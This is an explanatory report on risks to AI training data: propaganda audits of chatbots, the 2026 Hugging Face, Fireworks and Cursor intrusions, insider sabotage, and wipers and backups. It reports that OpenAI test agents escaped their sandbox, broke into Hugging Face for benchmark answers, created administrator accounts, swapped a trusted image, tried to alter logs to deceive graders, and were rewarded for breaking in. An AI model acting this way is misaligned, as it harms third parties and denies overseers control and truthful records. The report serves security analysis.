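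In July 2026, researchers at the British think tank Demos asked five models about more extreme material, in English, French and German. They used 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, including one that Ukraine processes dead soldiers into meat products. The founder of the Wagner mercenary force set up the foundation, a fake human rights group that the EU and the United States have sanctioned. Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, for Euronews, that 16.6% of answers endorsed the material, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning the sanctioned source, and 52% rejected the claims in some way.

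The Demos researchers tested at least some models in the form sold to software developers, not as consumer chatbots. OpenAI objected that the model tested, GPT-4.1 Mini, had since been retired and was never the public ChatGPT. Mistral similarly distinguished its raw models from its finished assistant. The results may therefore apply more to products that other companies build on cheap models than to the best-known chatbots.

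The highest rates come from questions that auditors chose because reliable coverage was missing. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on such questions. Claude repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral did so in 71% of its 128. These rates are not directly comparable with NewsGuard's because they include contested claims as well as false ones.

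| 2026 audit | Questions | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard (July), English | Neutral and leading, on pro-China claims | False answers | 24% |
| NewsGuard (July), Mandarin | The same | False answers | 33% |
| NPR | Neutral and leading, on Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims | Anything short of a full debunk | About 25% |
| Demos | Extreme claims from one sanctioned outlet | Endorsing the material or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
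| GDI | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | Contested or false claims repeated | 70–71% |

The most recent study suggests that such tests overstate the problem. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) summarises research the pair published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December. They built an automated system to query chatbots at a scale manual audits cannot reach. Leading chatbots repeated and cited Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier work had suggested, even on questions about narratives the Kremlin was promoting. The rates were lower still on general questions about Ukraine. When chatbots gave the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

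This is consistent with GDI's results, since a chatbot can answer most questions about Ukraine well and still fail on subjects that only propagandists have covered. Greene and Shapiro's findings are the better guide to the war as a whole because they cover far more questions. GDI's result shows how badly chatbots can do when an attacker finds or creates such a subject.

### Repeating, citing and having learned

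Press reports often fail to distinguish between a chatbot repeating a false claim, citing a propaganda site, and having been trained on that site's pages. Meduza (2025), for example, presented NewsGuard's March audit as evidence that a Russian network had flooded training data.

The audits can measure how often chatbots repeat a planted claim, but they do not show where the chatbots got it. In the April 2025 test, 17 of the 21 false answers cited no Pravda page. The chatbot may have used another site, drawn on its training data, or accepted what the user implied. Auditors could separate these causes by also asking about false claims that they had just invented and nobody had published. If chatbots accepted those as often as the planted ones, the planting would have had no effect. Neither NewsGuard nor Alyukov and colleagues report such a control.

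Auditors can also measure which sources a chatbot cites, if it lists them. But a chatbot may cite a source while rejecting its claim, and state media can be a legitimate source for a government's own position. In March 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, reported that "state-aligned propaganda appeared in 57 percent of responses", as quoted in AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). This was a count of sources, so it does not mean that 57% of answers were false. Counting by website misses copied articles here too. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, ChatGPT cited an RT article in three languages, but from an Azerbaijani site.

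None of these audits can show that a model was trained on propaganda, because a chatbot with web access may have found the claim seconds before answering. Some of NewsGuard's examples point clearly to retrieval. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated February 20, 2025, and NewsGuard published its audit on March 6, too soon for a developer to have trained and released a model on that page. To test for training, auditors would need to switch off web search, ask about claims published before the model's training data ended, and use a comparison model, as Waight and colleagues did. Maristany de las Casas writes that limited access to data makes it impossible to assess whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

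### What real users ask

An audit measures how often chatbots give false answers to questions the auditors wrote. The rate across all answers people receive also depends on how often users ask about planted claims. If a third of the answers about such claims were false, one answer in 300,000 would repeat a planted claim if one question in 100,000 concerned one, and one answer in 300 would if one question in 100 did. Neither NewsGuard nor its critics know which figure is closer to the actual rate.

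Google told NPR that the queries in its test were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use, but gave no figures. Surveys give only a rough upper limit on how many people might see planted claims through chatbots. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that about 10% of Americans get news from chatbots at least sometimes, but that figure covers all news, most of which has nothing to do with planted stories. Users who have already seen a false claim on social media may be more likely to ask about it, and to ask leading questions, which chatbots handle worst.

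The audits also do not measure whether a false answer changes what anyone believes, which would take an experiment with users. AI companies could work out from their own logs how often people ask questions like those in the audits. Alyukov and colleagues have asked the companies to release aggregated data on how people use chatbots, which would let researchers weight each type of question by how often it is asked.

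## Incident reports of break-ins at AI companies, data hosts and suppliers

An attacker who breaks into a developer's data storage systems does not need to get planted text past crawlers and filters. The important facts about each break-in are how the intruder got in, what they reached, whether anyone altered or destroyed data, and how the victim knows. The 2026 incidents involved a good deal of theft and some altered software, but none of the companies has reported poisoned training data.

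### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets that developers publish for others to download, so an intruder there could in principle alter data used in many training runs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes how autonomous AI agents broke into part of the company's production systems. They got in through a malicious dataset, which made one of the servers that process uploaded datasets run the intruder's code. The agents then took over the underlying machine, collected access keys and spread into several internal clusters over a weekend.

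Hugging Face did not yet know who was running the agents. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that they were its own. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards while testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must find and exploit software flaws. The agents left the test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in supporting software. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

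The agents were looking for answers to the benchmark. OpenAI notes in its technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. Some agents inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the forensic account published on July 27, reconstructs about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. That number is a poor measure of damage. Most of the actions failed, Fortune (2026) reports, and 3,779 took place on the first day, when the agents were still leaving OpenAI's environment and setting up a way to send commands, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze.

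In the successful attempts, the agents gained administrator-level access in several clusters within 13 hours of controlling a single server process. They ran code on 41 of the processes that handle datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. One stolen credential gave them access to several clusters because someone had mistakenly given its account full administrator rights.

The agents took much less customer data than this access allowed. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to contain material from ExploitGym or a related benchmark, CyberGym, according to the company's summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. A developer who later trained on that dataset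 could have unknowingly given a model answers to a private test.

Neither company has reported any destruction of Hugging Face's data. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the forensic account, said every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud services ran in a mode that only simulates the result.

The agents did gain permission to change Hugging Face's source code. On July 13 they modified a private repository, opened a draft proposal to merge the change, and set off an automated job that sent a signal to an outside machine. OpenAI reports that the change never reached a release or a production system. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face's own review found no unauthorised changes or branches in its repositories. The two accounts are consistent if Hugging Face meant that no such change remained when it looked.

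Hugging Face detected the intrusion with monitoring software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Several tools had already raised signals, but nobody connected them as the attack accelerated. The company reconstructed the attack from its own records and from logs recovered from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack commands, so the company ran an open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers.

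OpenAI learned of its role separately, after a security alert on July 19 led its staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed the next day that it had already replaced two of them. The two companies had found the same credentials independently, which is good evidence that they were investigating the same intrusion.

### What "no evidence of tampering" establishes

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). How much this absence of evidence proves depends on what the company could check. Its published software packages matched their expected cryptographic hashes, which is positive evidence that they were intact, provided the intruder could not also alter the list of expected hashes.

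The statement that nobody found an unauthorised change is weaker because it depends on the logs. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* makes a similar distinction, noting that an intruder may have had the access needed to publish a malicious package even if none was published.

Public datasets are harder to verify than packages because their owners legitimately change them. Even a complete version history may not show whether the owner or a thief made the latest edit, since an edit made with stolen credentials appears as the owner's own. The agents had found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet, all with write permission. Anyone holding one of these could alter that user's datasets without breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents used public dataset pages to pass commands and store stolen files. Adding this material to the site is different from corrupting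 examples that other people would train on.

The logs may also be incomplete. The 17,600 actions are only those Hugging Face could recover, and a simple search of its logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the agents had encoded their traffic. The company found the rest after reproducing the encoding key. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their own message logs to deceive automated graders, although none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. A harmful edit to a dataset could also be small, since a few hundred documents were enough to plant a backdoor in controlled experiments.

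Tampering with public training data still seems unlikely in this case, because the agents were searching for test solutions and corrupting unrelated datasets would not have helped them. That reasoning depends on the intruder's purpose, so it would not apply to a similar break-in by a hostile state. The intrusion is strong evidence that an outsider can gain write access at a major data host, but we can infer little from it about whether the host would notice a few hundred altered documents.

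### What the agents altered inside OpenAI

The agents made a more clearly harmful change in OpenAI's own research systems. Jobs there run from images, which are packaged copies of the software a job needs. Beginning on July 9, agents replaced a trusted CyberGym image in a shared cache with their own version, so that a machine used in the test would run their code when it next started. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that any job had used the agents' version.

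The replacement targeted a test, but OpenAI used the same research environment for training runs, and training jobs also load shared software. An attacker who replaced an image for a training job could change how the job reads or filters data without altering the stored dataset, so checking the dataset's digest would not reveal the change.

OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, but the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Heavy traffic from the agents then caused an unplanned outage of the internal package service on July 4. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account and took the service offline. They rebuilt it, but the agents found another way in. After the alert on July 19, responders removed 22 administrator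 accounts that models had created.

The message board also affected training. The board began in May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking for a file it could not reach, and other agents found similar notes and answered them. OpenAI's later review of one training run found that agents increasingly shared data and probed systems when they were not supposed to. Some earned rewards for this, and reinforcement learning then strengthened the behaviour. For example, an agent asked to recreate a hidden program earned a reward by breaking into the place that stored the original and copying it.

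In that training run, the agents exploited faults in their tasks and influenced other agents that were supposed to work alone. No outside attacker had corrupted the run. Banerjee and Aarne had worried that AI agents would use their access to tamper with a successor's training. The evidence from OpenAI does not show that, since the agents were seeking higher scores on their own tasks, but it shows that models can change the conditions of a training run without their developer noticing for weeks. OpenAI later stopped training the research model. Its wider training pauses belong with the records of interrupted runs.

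### Fireworks and the companies that relied on it

Fireworks runs openly available models for other companies and has more than 10,000 customers. On October 6, 2026, it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) brings together the public statements that followed. Fireworks first reported that the intruder had reached secrets, such as access keys, that customers had stored for evaluation jobs. It had no evidence at that point that anyone had accessed customers' models, datasets or training data.

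On November 9, after an investigation by the security company Palo Alto Networks, Fireworks said that the intruder had also reached datasets and incomplete model weights belonging to a limited set of accounts. In a second breach, on October 24, the intruder reached some of Fireworks' research machines through an attack on the cloud provider that hosted them, and ran an unauthorised program.

David says hackers accessed the datasets in the first breach, while Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, lists the datasets after describing the second. If David is right, the early assurance was wrong, and "no evidence" meant only that investigators had not yet found the access. If hackers accessed the datasets in the second breach, the assurance was correct but soon out of date. Either way, a customer who took the first notice as final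 would have been misled.

Greig's report mentions no altered or deleted data. Fireworks attributed the attack to a financially motivated group, which could sell stolen data or access but would gain little by quietly changing a customer's dataset. The theft could still make poisoning easier, because an attacker who has read a company's post-training data knows its format and subjects and can write more convincing additions. It is unclear whether the intruder could have modified the datasets as well as read them.

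The breach did lead to altered software at another company. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, had used Fireworks to train and run models. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to an access key it had issued to Fireworks. The key unlocked a store of agent traces, records of what Cursor's coding agents had done for users, mostly in 2025. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) explains that the key was read-only, so the attackers could not have used it to poison the traces.

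Some traces still contained users' and systems' credentials. The attackers used these to enter more of Cursor's systems, and on October 29 they placed a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, a coding assistant, on the servers behind Cursor's extension marketplace. Rojas (2026) reports in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that the copy was available for about 11 hours and exposed up to 5,000 developers to a remote-access backdoor.

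Read-only access therefore protected the stored traces but not the rest of the company, because nobody had removed the secrets from the data. Other developers could have the same weakness, since records of agents at work are useful training data and often contain the keys the agents used. Cursor put the share of users whose traces were exposed at under 0.05%, and the share of customers who lost credentials at under 0.01%. That was still enough for the attackers to get further in, because they needed only a few working credentials.

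Two other Fireworks customers reported losses of confidential data. Notion, which makes a digital workspace, said the intruder had accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces (Arghire, 2026, *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*). Uber reported that someone had used a supplier's credentials to read drivers' licence data. David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three customers' losses.

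### Thieves who resell access to models

Fireworks linked its breaches to a wider crime called LLMjacking, in which thieves take over a company's paid access to language models and resell it. Google's security researchers described victims in finance, retail, technology and transport. Greig reports their finding that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases and totalled $1 million at some organisations before they cut the thieves off.

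Attackers also targeted gateways, which are programs that route a company's requests to different AI models and therefore store credentials for many services. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes how intruders exploited installations of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, to steal credentials, set up lasting access and mine cryptocurrency on the victims' machines.

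An intruder who controls a gateway could also change questions or answers as they pass through. If the company later trained a model on its saved conversations, the altered answers would become training data. This is plausible, but the attacks that Gund and Maniath describe were meant to steal access and computing power.

These cases support Banerjee and Aarne's judgement that criminals make more money from theft than from poisoning. But Google's researchers found that some groups specialise in breaking into systems and then hand the access to others who resell it. An attacker who wants to poison data for political reasons could buy that access, although Greig reports no such sale.

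### The ByteDance intern

Insiders can sabotage training without stolen credentials. In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training in one of its research projects. It had dismissed the intern that August.

Posts on Chinese social media claimed the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said the interference had not affected its commercial products or its large language models. In November 2024 the company sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

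Neither end of this range is a measurement. The social media posts were anonymous, ByteDance had a commercial reason to play down the harm, and the amount a company demands in court may differ from the cost of the lost work. ByteDance's statement is still good evidence that the sabotage happened, because the company had nothing to gain by inventing it.

Anonymous accounts alleged that the intern had changed shared code and model files, so that colleagues' experiments failed or gave inconsistent results. If so, much of the loss would have been the time engineers spent looking for ordinary bugs. Training runs often fail for innocent reasons, so sabotage can go unnoticed for some time. The interference was also sabotage in Banerjee and Aarne's sense, because it made research slower and less reliable. No one has shown that the intern planted a particular behaviour in a model.

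### Did public code repositories poison DeepSeek?

Banerjee and Aarne's real-world example of a backdoor involved no break-in. Pliny the Liberator used text planted in public code repositories to get past DeepSeek R1's safety training. This counts as poisoning only if DeepSeek had trained the model on those repositories.

Web retrieval could explain the same result. With search switched on, DeepSeek's chatbot could have found the text and followed its instructions without any change to the model's weights. R1 was also easy to manipulate by ordinary means. In January 2025, Cisco researchers reported that it had failed to block any of the 50 harmful prompts they tried. A harmful answer to an unusual phrase is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned the phrase as a trigger.

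Because DeepSeek published R1's weights, anyone can test the claim on a computer without web access. A tester would compare the published trigger with similar phrases that had never appeared online, then repeat the test on a model whose training data ended before the text was posted. If only R1 responded, and only to the published phrase, training would be the likely cause. Turning off search alone would rule out retrieval but not an ordinary weakness in R1's safety training. Without such a comparison, poisoning remains an unproven explanation for the successful jailbreak.

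### Surveys in which firms report poisoning

Data poisoning appears far more common in surveys than in incident reports. In 2025 IO, a British company that sells compliance software, surveyed about 3,000 security managers in the United Kingdom and the United States. It reported that 26% of their organisations had suffered data poisoning in the previous year.

That would be nearly 800 victims in one sample. Companies often keep breaches quiet, so the lack of 800 public reports does not disprove the figure. But most firms use models that other companies trained, and many have no training set of their own to poison. A manager might count a false document in a search system, a manipulated prompt or bad data as poisoning. IO also sells products to firms worried about such threats.

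A bigger difficulty is that firms may not detect poisoning. The backdoored models in controlled experiments did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a manager who answers "no" may be wrong too. A useful survey would have to ask which data changed, how the firm found out and what the change did to the model. Without those details, the 26% is the share of managers who believe they have suffered poisoning, and the share actually attacked could be higher or lower.

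The cases with enough detail to compare differ in what the intruder or insider did to data and systems.

| Case | Theft | Alteration | Destruction or lost work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Test datasets, private code, credentials | Private code changed but never released; no tampering with public models or datasets found | No destroyed data reported |
| OpenAI's research systems, May–July 2026 | Credentials and a signing key | Trusted software image replaced; no sign that any job used it | Package service outage |
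| Fireworks, October 2026 | Datasets, incomplete weights, secrets, billing data | None reported | None reported |
| Cursor, October 2026 | Agent traces and credentials | Malicious extension available for about 11 hours | None reported |
| ByteDance, 2024 | None reported | Interference with model training | Lost research work, amount disputed |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | None | Poisoning claimed but unproven | None |

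## Records of destroyed data and what could be restored

Nobody has publicly reported a cyberattack that destroyed a major AI training set. In the closest known case, an employee of a Beijing company deleted 89 terabytes of models and training data in 2024. Other records of lost data come from accidents and from attacks on power companies, libraries and government offices. These records help show how organisations lose data and how much they recover, but not how often anyone attacks training data.

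### The Beijing deletion

华龙网's *员工为干私活腾空间用代码17小时删光公司89TB数据，被判赔20.4万元* (2026), a reprint from the newspaper of China's state prosecutors, describes how an engineer surnamed Wang deleted 89 TB of his company's data to free up space for private work. He was secretly using the company's chips to train models for an acquaintance. On the afternoon of September 3, 2024, he logged in to a cluster that his department no longer had permission to use. He opened a folder belonging to the AI games department, entered a command that deletes everything without a confirmation prompt, and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff traced it to his computer.

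Wang said he had thought the cluster was abandoned. Prosecutors used his chat messages to argue that he wanted to clear space for his private work, and the court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison.

The folder held models for generating and rendering 3D objects, along with their training data. The games department stopped all development and recovered most of the files in nearly 20 days. Auditors estimated that the recovery cost about 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000), four-fifths of it for wages and the rest for computing. The estimate excludes losses from the three-week delay.

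In November 2024, OpenAI engineers accidentally erased one of two virtual machines on which lawyers for the *New York Times* were searching its training datasets for the newspaper's articles. The training data itself was not lost. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*, OpenAI blamed a configuration change the lawyers had requested, and said it had removed only file names and folder structure from a temporary drive. Even so, the lawyers could not use the recovered files to trace the articles and had to redo weeks of work. Losing the records of where each document came from could cause similar problems for a training set, even if its text survived.

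### How wipers and ransomware make data unusable

MITRE's *Data Destruction* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, explains that an ordinary delete command often removes only the pointer to a file. The contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them, so specialists may be able to recover them. The Beijing company may have recovered files this way or had copies elsewhere. A wiper prevents such recovery by overwriting the contents.

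Overwriting large files takes time, and someone may stop the attack before it finishes. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes two wipers from December 2025 that damage only parts of each file. DynoWiper writes 16-byte blocks of random data at up to 4,096 places, always including the start of the file, and later deletes the file. This overwrites at most about 65 kilobytes, or less than 0.01% of a one-gigabyte file. Much of a large plain-text dataset might therefore still be on the disk, but a compressed one would be harder to salvage.

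The other wiper, LazyWiper, overwrites about two-thirds of each file. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote its overwriting code. The code was meant to save time but runs more slowly than overwriting the whole file would.

Ransomware encrypts files so that nobody can read them without a key, which the attacker offers to sell, but paying does not always recover the data. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack that an AI agent appears to have run from start to finish. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records with a random key, which it displayed once and never saved, so nobody could have decrypted the records even if the victim had paid.

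The same operator returned in July 2026 with ransomware built for AI companies. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) lists about 180 file types the ransomware encrypts, including model checkpoints and the main formats for training datasets. Clark, who works for the security software vendor Sysdig, estimates that rebuilding one fine-tuned business model would cost $75,000 to $500,000, but a victim with a usable backup could restore the model's files instead. The server the agent entered seems to have been a researchers' decoy, since Clark mentions text planted for the agent to read. The attack is therefore good evidence that criminals now want to hold training data to ransom, but it does not show that any company has lost such data.

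An organisation with a recent backup has less reason to pay a ransom and recovers faster from a wiper, so attackers go after backups too. LazyWiper's list of targets includes several backup formats, as well as .txt and .json, which developers often use for text datasets. The July ransomware contains code to delete the recovery copies that Windows keeps. An intruder with an administrator's password may not need malware to destroy data in cloud storage. In 2014 an intruder used the cloud control panel of Code Spaces, a company that stored other firms' software, to delete most of its data and backups, and the company closed.

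A backup gives little protection if the account that can delete the original can also delete the copy. MITRE advises keeping backups off the system and requiring a second proof of identity before anyone can delete cloud storage. AI training requires many machines to have fast access to the data, so an intruder who controls those machines may get the same access. In 2026 a group called TeamPCP deleted files across clusters of machines managed by Kubernetes, software that many companies also use for AI work.

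### Wiper attacks on Ukraine and Poland

HermeticWiper struck Ukrainian organisations on February 23, 2022, the day before Russia's full-scale invasion. CCDCOE's *HermeticWiper malware attack (2022)*, a case file from a NATO-affiliated research centre, describes how the malware overwrote files, disabled the Windows backup service and damaged the part of the disk a computer needs to start. Microsoft counted roughly 300 disabled systems in more than a dozen organisations. At one border crossing, officials had to process refugees on paper. The attackers seem to have entered at least some networks by December 2021, which gave them about two months to find targets.

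On December 29, 2025, attackers in Poland hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant with nearly half a million customers. They ruined the farms' control equipment, which cut contact with the grid operators, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the plant, the data-wiping malware DynoWiper had started on more than 100 machines when security software detected changes to decoy files and halted it. The attackers tried a modified version that day, which also failed. They then started a server from a separate operating system and overwrote parts of its disks directly.

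The attackers also reached a second plant, where they shut down a turbine and a water treatment system. Customers did not lose heat or electricity, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers breach Polish power plant* (2026).

Investigators in both countries counted machines and sites, but these counts do not measure how much data the victims lost. A wiped office computer may have held nothing unique, while one storage server could hold a company's entire dataset. The attacks show that states or groups close to them are willing to destroy data on a large scale, and that decoy files can stop a wiper before it finishes.

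### Losses of research and public data

The largest documented losses of research and government files were accidents. In December 2021, a supercomputer at Kyoto University deleted 77 terabytes, or 34 million files, belonging to 14 research groups. The Stack traces the loss to a script from the manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, that was supposed to delete old log files. Engineers replaced the script while it was running, and the computer loaded the new version partway through. The variable naming the log folder had no value at that point, so the script began deleting users' files older than ten days instead. Four of the 14 groups could not get their data back, so the permanent loss was smaller than 77 terabytes.

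On September 26, 2025, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, destroyed 96 systems, and staff shut down another 551 to protect them from the heat, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. The only destroyed system without a backup was G-Drive, which held 858 terabytes of officials' working files. The government judged those files difficult to recover, as The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* reports.

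Reports agree that 858 terabytes were lost but differ on how many people were affected. PC Gamer's *Data center fire in South Korea* gives 125,000 users, while MLex's *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup* refers to about 750,000 officials. The reported loss is plausible with either number, since each official had up to 30 gigabytes of space and even 125,000 users could have stored 3,750 terabytes. The larger figure may include everyone entitled to an account. PC Gamer also repeats the explanation that G-Drive was too big to back up, which is hard to accept because 858 terabytes would fit on 43 hard disks of 20 terabytes each.

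The other systems were slow to return even with backups. W.Media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025) reports that 450 of 709 disrupted services were running again by October 23. Its headline presents this as more than 60% of the data, but the figure counts services. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that none of the 96 destroyed systems had standby servers that could take over. It also questions official claims about daily backups.

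In October 2023, ransomware attackers stole about 600 gigabytes of files from the British Library, encrypted others and destroyed some servers. The Library said in its March 2024 review that it had secure copies of its digital collections but no working systems on which to restore them, partly because its older software could not simply be run on new equipment. A year after the attack, readers still could not use the UK Web Archive, which the Library hosts.

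In 2020, the University of California, San Francisco, paid criminals about $1.14 million for a decryption key after ransomware encrypted servers at its medical school, because some of the data was important to its academic work. In 2023, attackers used malware called MultiLayer Wiper against Israeli universities and technology companies. According to MITRE's entry on the malware, it overwrote files on the victim's own machine but only deleted those on network drives, which may have left the network files easier to recover.

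The Internet Archive, an American nonprofit, runs the Wayback Machine, which holds copies of many web pages that no longer exist elsewhere. In October 2024, attackers stole the details of about 31 million of its user accounts, defaced its website and flooded it with traffic until it went offline. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, said the archived data was not corrupted, and the Wayback Machine returned in read-only form within a week.

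| Case | Attack or accident | Measured damage | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto University, 2021 | Accident | 77 TB deleted | Files of 10 of the 14 research groups |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Attack | About 300 systems disabled | Experts considered the machines unrecoverable |
| British Library, 2023 | Attack | 600 GB stolen; amount destroyed not published | Collections survived, but services took many months |
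| Beijing company, 2024 | Deliberate deletion by an employee | 89 TB deleted | Most files, in nearly 20 days |
| Internet Archive, 2024 | Attack | 31 million account records stolen | Archive reported intact |
| South Korea, 2025 | Accident | 858 TB with no backup; 96 systems destroyed | 450 of 709 services within four weeks |
| Poland, 2025 | Attack | Wiper started on over 100 machines at one plant | Security software halted the wiper |

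### How big a text corpus is

FineWeb had about 15 trillion tokens when its developers released it in 2024. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so the size of such a dataset is easy to estimate:

15 trillion tokens × 4 bytes = 60 trillion bytes = 60 terabytes

This is less than Kyoto University or the Beijing company deleted, and about 7% of what South Korea lost. It would fit on three 20-terabyte hard disks. Copying it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, which is ordinary in a data centre, would take about 13 hours. A developer can therefore keep several copies in different places for a tiny fraction of the cost of training a large model.

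The raw material takes up more space than the finished dataset. One monthly release of Common Crawl is hundreds of terabytes before compression, and video collections can be larger. A developer who lost the finished dataset but still had the crawl would have to repeat the filtering, which takes computing and engineers' time.

### Which data could be replaced

How much an attacker could achieve by destroying data depends on whether anyone else has it and whether the developer could make it again.

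| Kind of data | Other copies | What replacing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Public crawls | Common Crawl and many developers | Downloading and filtering again |
| Web pages since deleted | Only whoever saved them | Often impossible |
| Licensed books, news and images | Usually the publisher | A new delivery, and perhaps a new contract |
| Human feedback | Usually only the developer and its contractors | Paying people to repeat the work |
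| Private logs of users or agents | Usually only the company | Waiting for new activity, since the old cannot be repeated |
| Synthetic data, which models write | Usually only the developer | Running the models again |

Public text is the hardest data to destroy, because an attacker would have to reach copies in many organisations at once. But a fresh crawl would not restore an old dataset, because files change or disappear. Carlini and colleagues found that most of the images in a 2018 dataset had changed or disappeared within five years. Many sites now also block AI crawlers, so a developer may no longer have permission to fetch pages it saved years ago.

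The cost of replacing synthetic data depends mainly on the model that generated it. At $1 per million tokens, regenerating a trillion tokens would cost $1 million. The new text would also differ from the old unless the developer had kept the original model, prompts and settings.

Human feedback and private logs are much harder to replace, but feedback takes up little space. A million records of 8,000 bytes each come to 8 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Each extra copy of private logs is another place a thief could take them from, as intruders did with Cursor's agent traces. A company may also have promised to delete users' conversations after a set time, which limits how long it can keep backups.

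### When every backup contains the same alteration

Deletion is usually obvious. In Beijing, the staff noticed within a day and could reuse every file they recovered. Careful alterations are harder to notice. Adding the 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiments to a 60-terabyte dataset would increase its size by only about 1.7 megabytes, or roughly 0.000003%.

Backups made after a dataset is altered copy the altered data. Suppose a company makes a backup every night and keeps each one for 30 days. If an intruder changes the dataset on March 1 and the company discovers this on May 1, every remaining backup contains the change, and none can restore the original data. By then the company may also have trained a model on the altered data and need to retrain it.

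The company could find the altered documents by comparing the current data with an older copy that nobody can modify. This works well for a finished dataset that should never change, but it is harder with feedback or logs, which change legitimately every day.

Silently altering data is worse than deleting it when the company has good backups but discovers the change late. Deletion can be worse when no other copy exists, because a company that finds a few hundred poisoned documents can remove them and keep the rest.

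## Operating records of interrupted training and cut communications

Training can stop if the chips lose power or contact with each other, even when all the data is intact. An attacker might try to cause this by cutting cables or launching a denial-of-service attack, which floods a public server with so much traffic that it cannot answer real users. But most of the traffic in a training run stays on site, so these attacks threaten the work around a run more than the run itself.

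### Which parts of training need outside connections

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operating record from the Korean software company Lablup, describes a cluster of 504 chips with three physically separate networks. One carries the results that the chips exchange at every training step, at up to 3.2 terabits per second per server. Another links the servers to storage, where they read training data and save checkpoints. The third is for management. The chips can exchange results and reach storage without the internet.

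Reading the training text takes little network capacity. At four bytes per token, Olmo 3's pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens is about 24 terabytes. Spread over the 47 days it took to train the 32-billion-parameter model, that is about 6 megabytes per second, which a home broadband line could carry. A developer can easily copy the whole dataset to the site before the run starts.

Outside connections matter more before a training run, when the developer crawls the web or moves datasets between sites. They also matter in reinforcement learning if agents practise on the live internet. OpenAI has removed that dependence for security reasons, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

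The largest runs depend on links between buildings. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster that occupies several nearby buildings. Data takes about 30 times as long to travel between chips in different buildings as between chips in the same rack. Meta's engineers therefore divide the chips into groups, each within one building, and each group trains its own copy of the model on different text. The groups combine their weight changes after every step.

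In conventional training, where every chip waits for all the others, cutting the links between buildings would stop the run within one training step. An attacker would have to reach those particular links, because cutting an undersea cable would not stop the run. A run split between distant cities would be more exposed, because long cables are harder to guard.

| Activity | Connection it uses | What a cut cable or a flood of traffic could do |
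|---|---|---|
| Crawling the web | Internet | Delay it, or put some sites out of reach |
| Moving datasets and checkpoints between sites | Internet or private long-distance lines | Delay it until another route is available |
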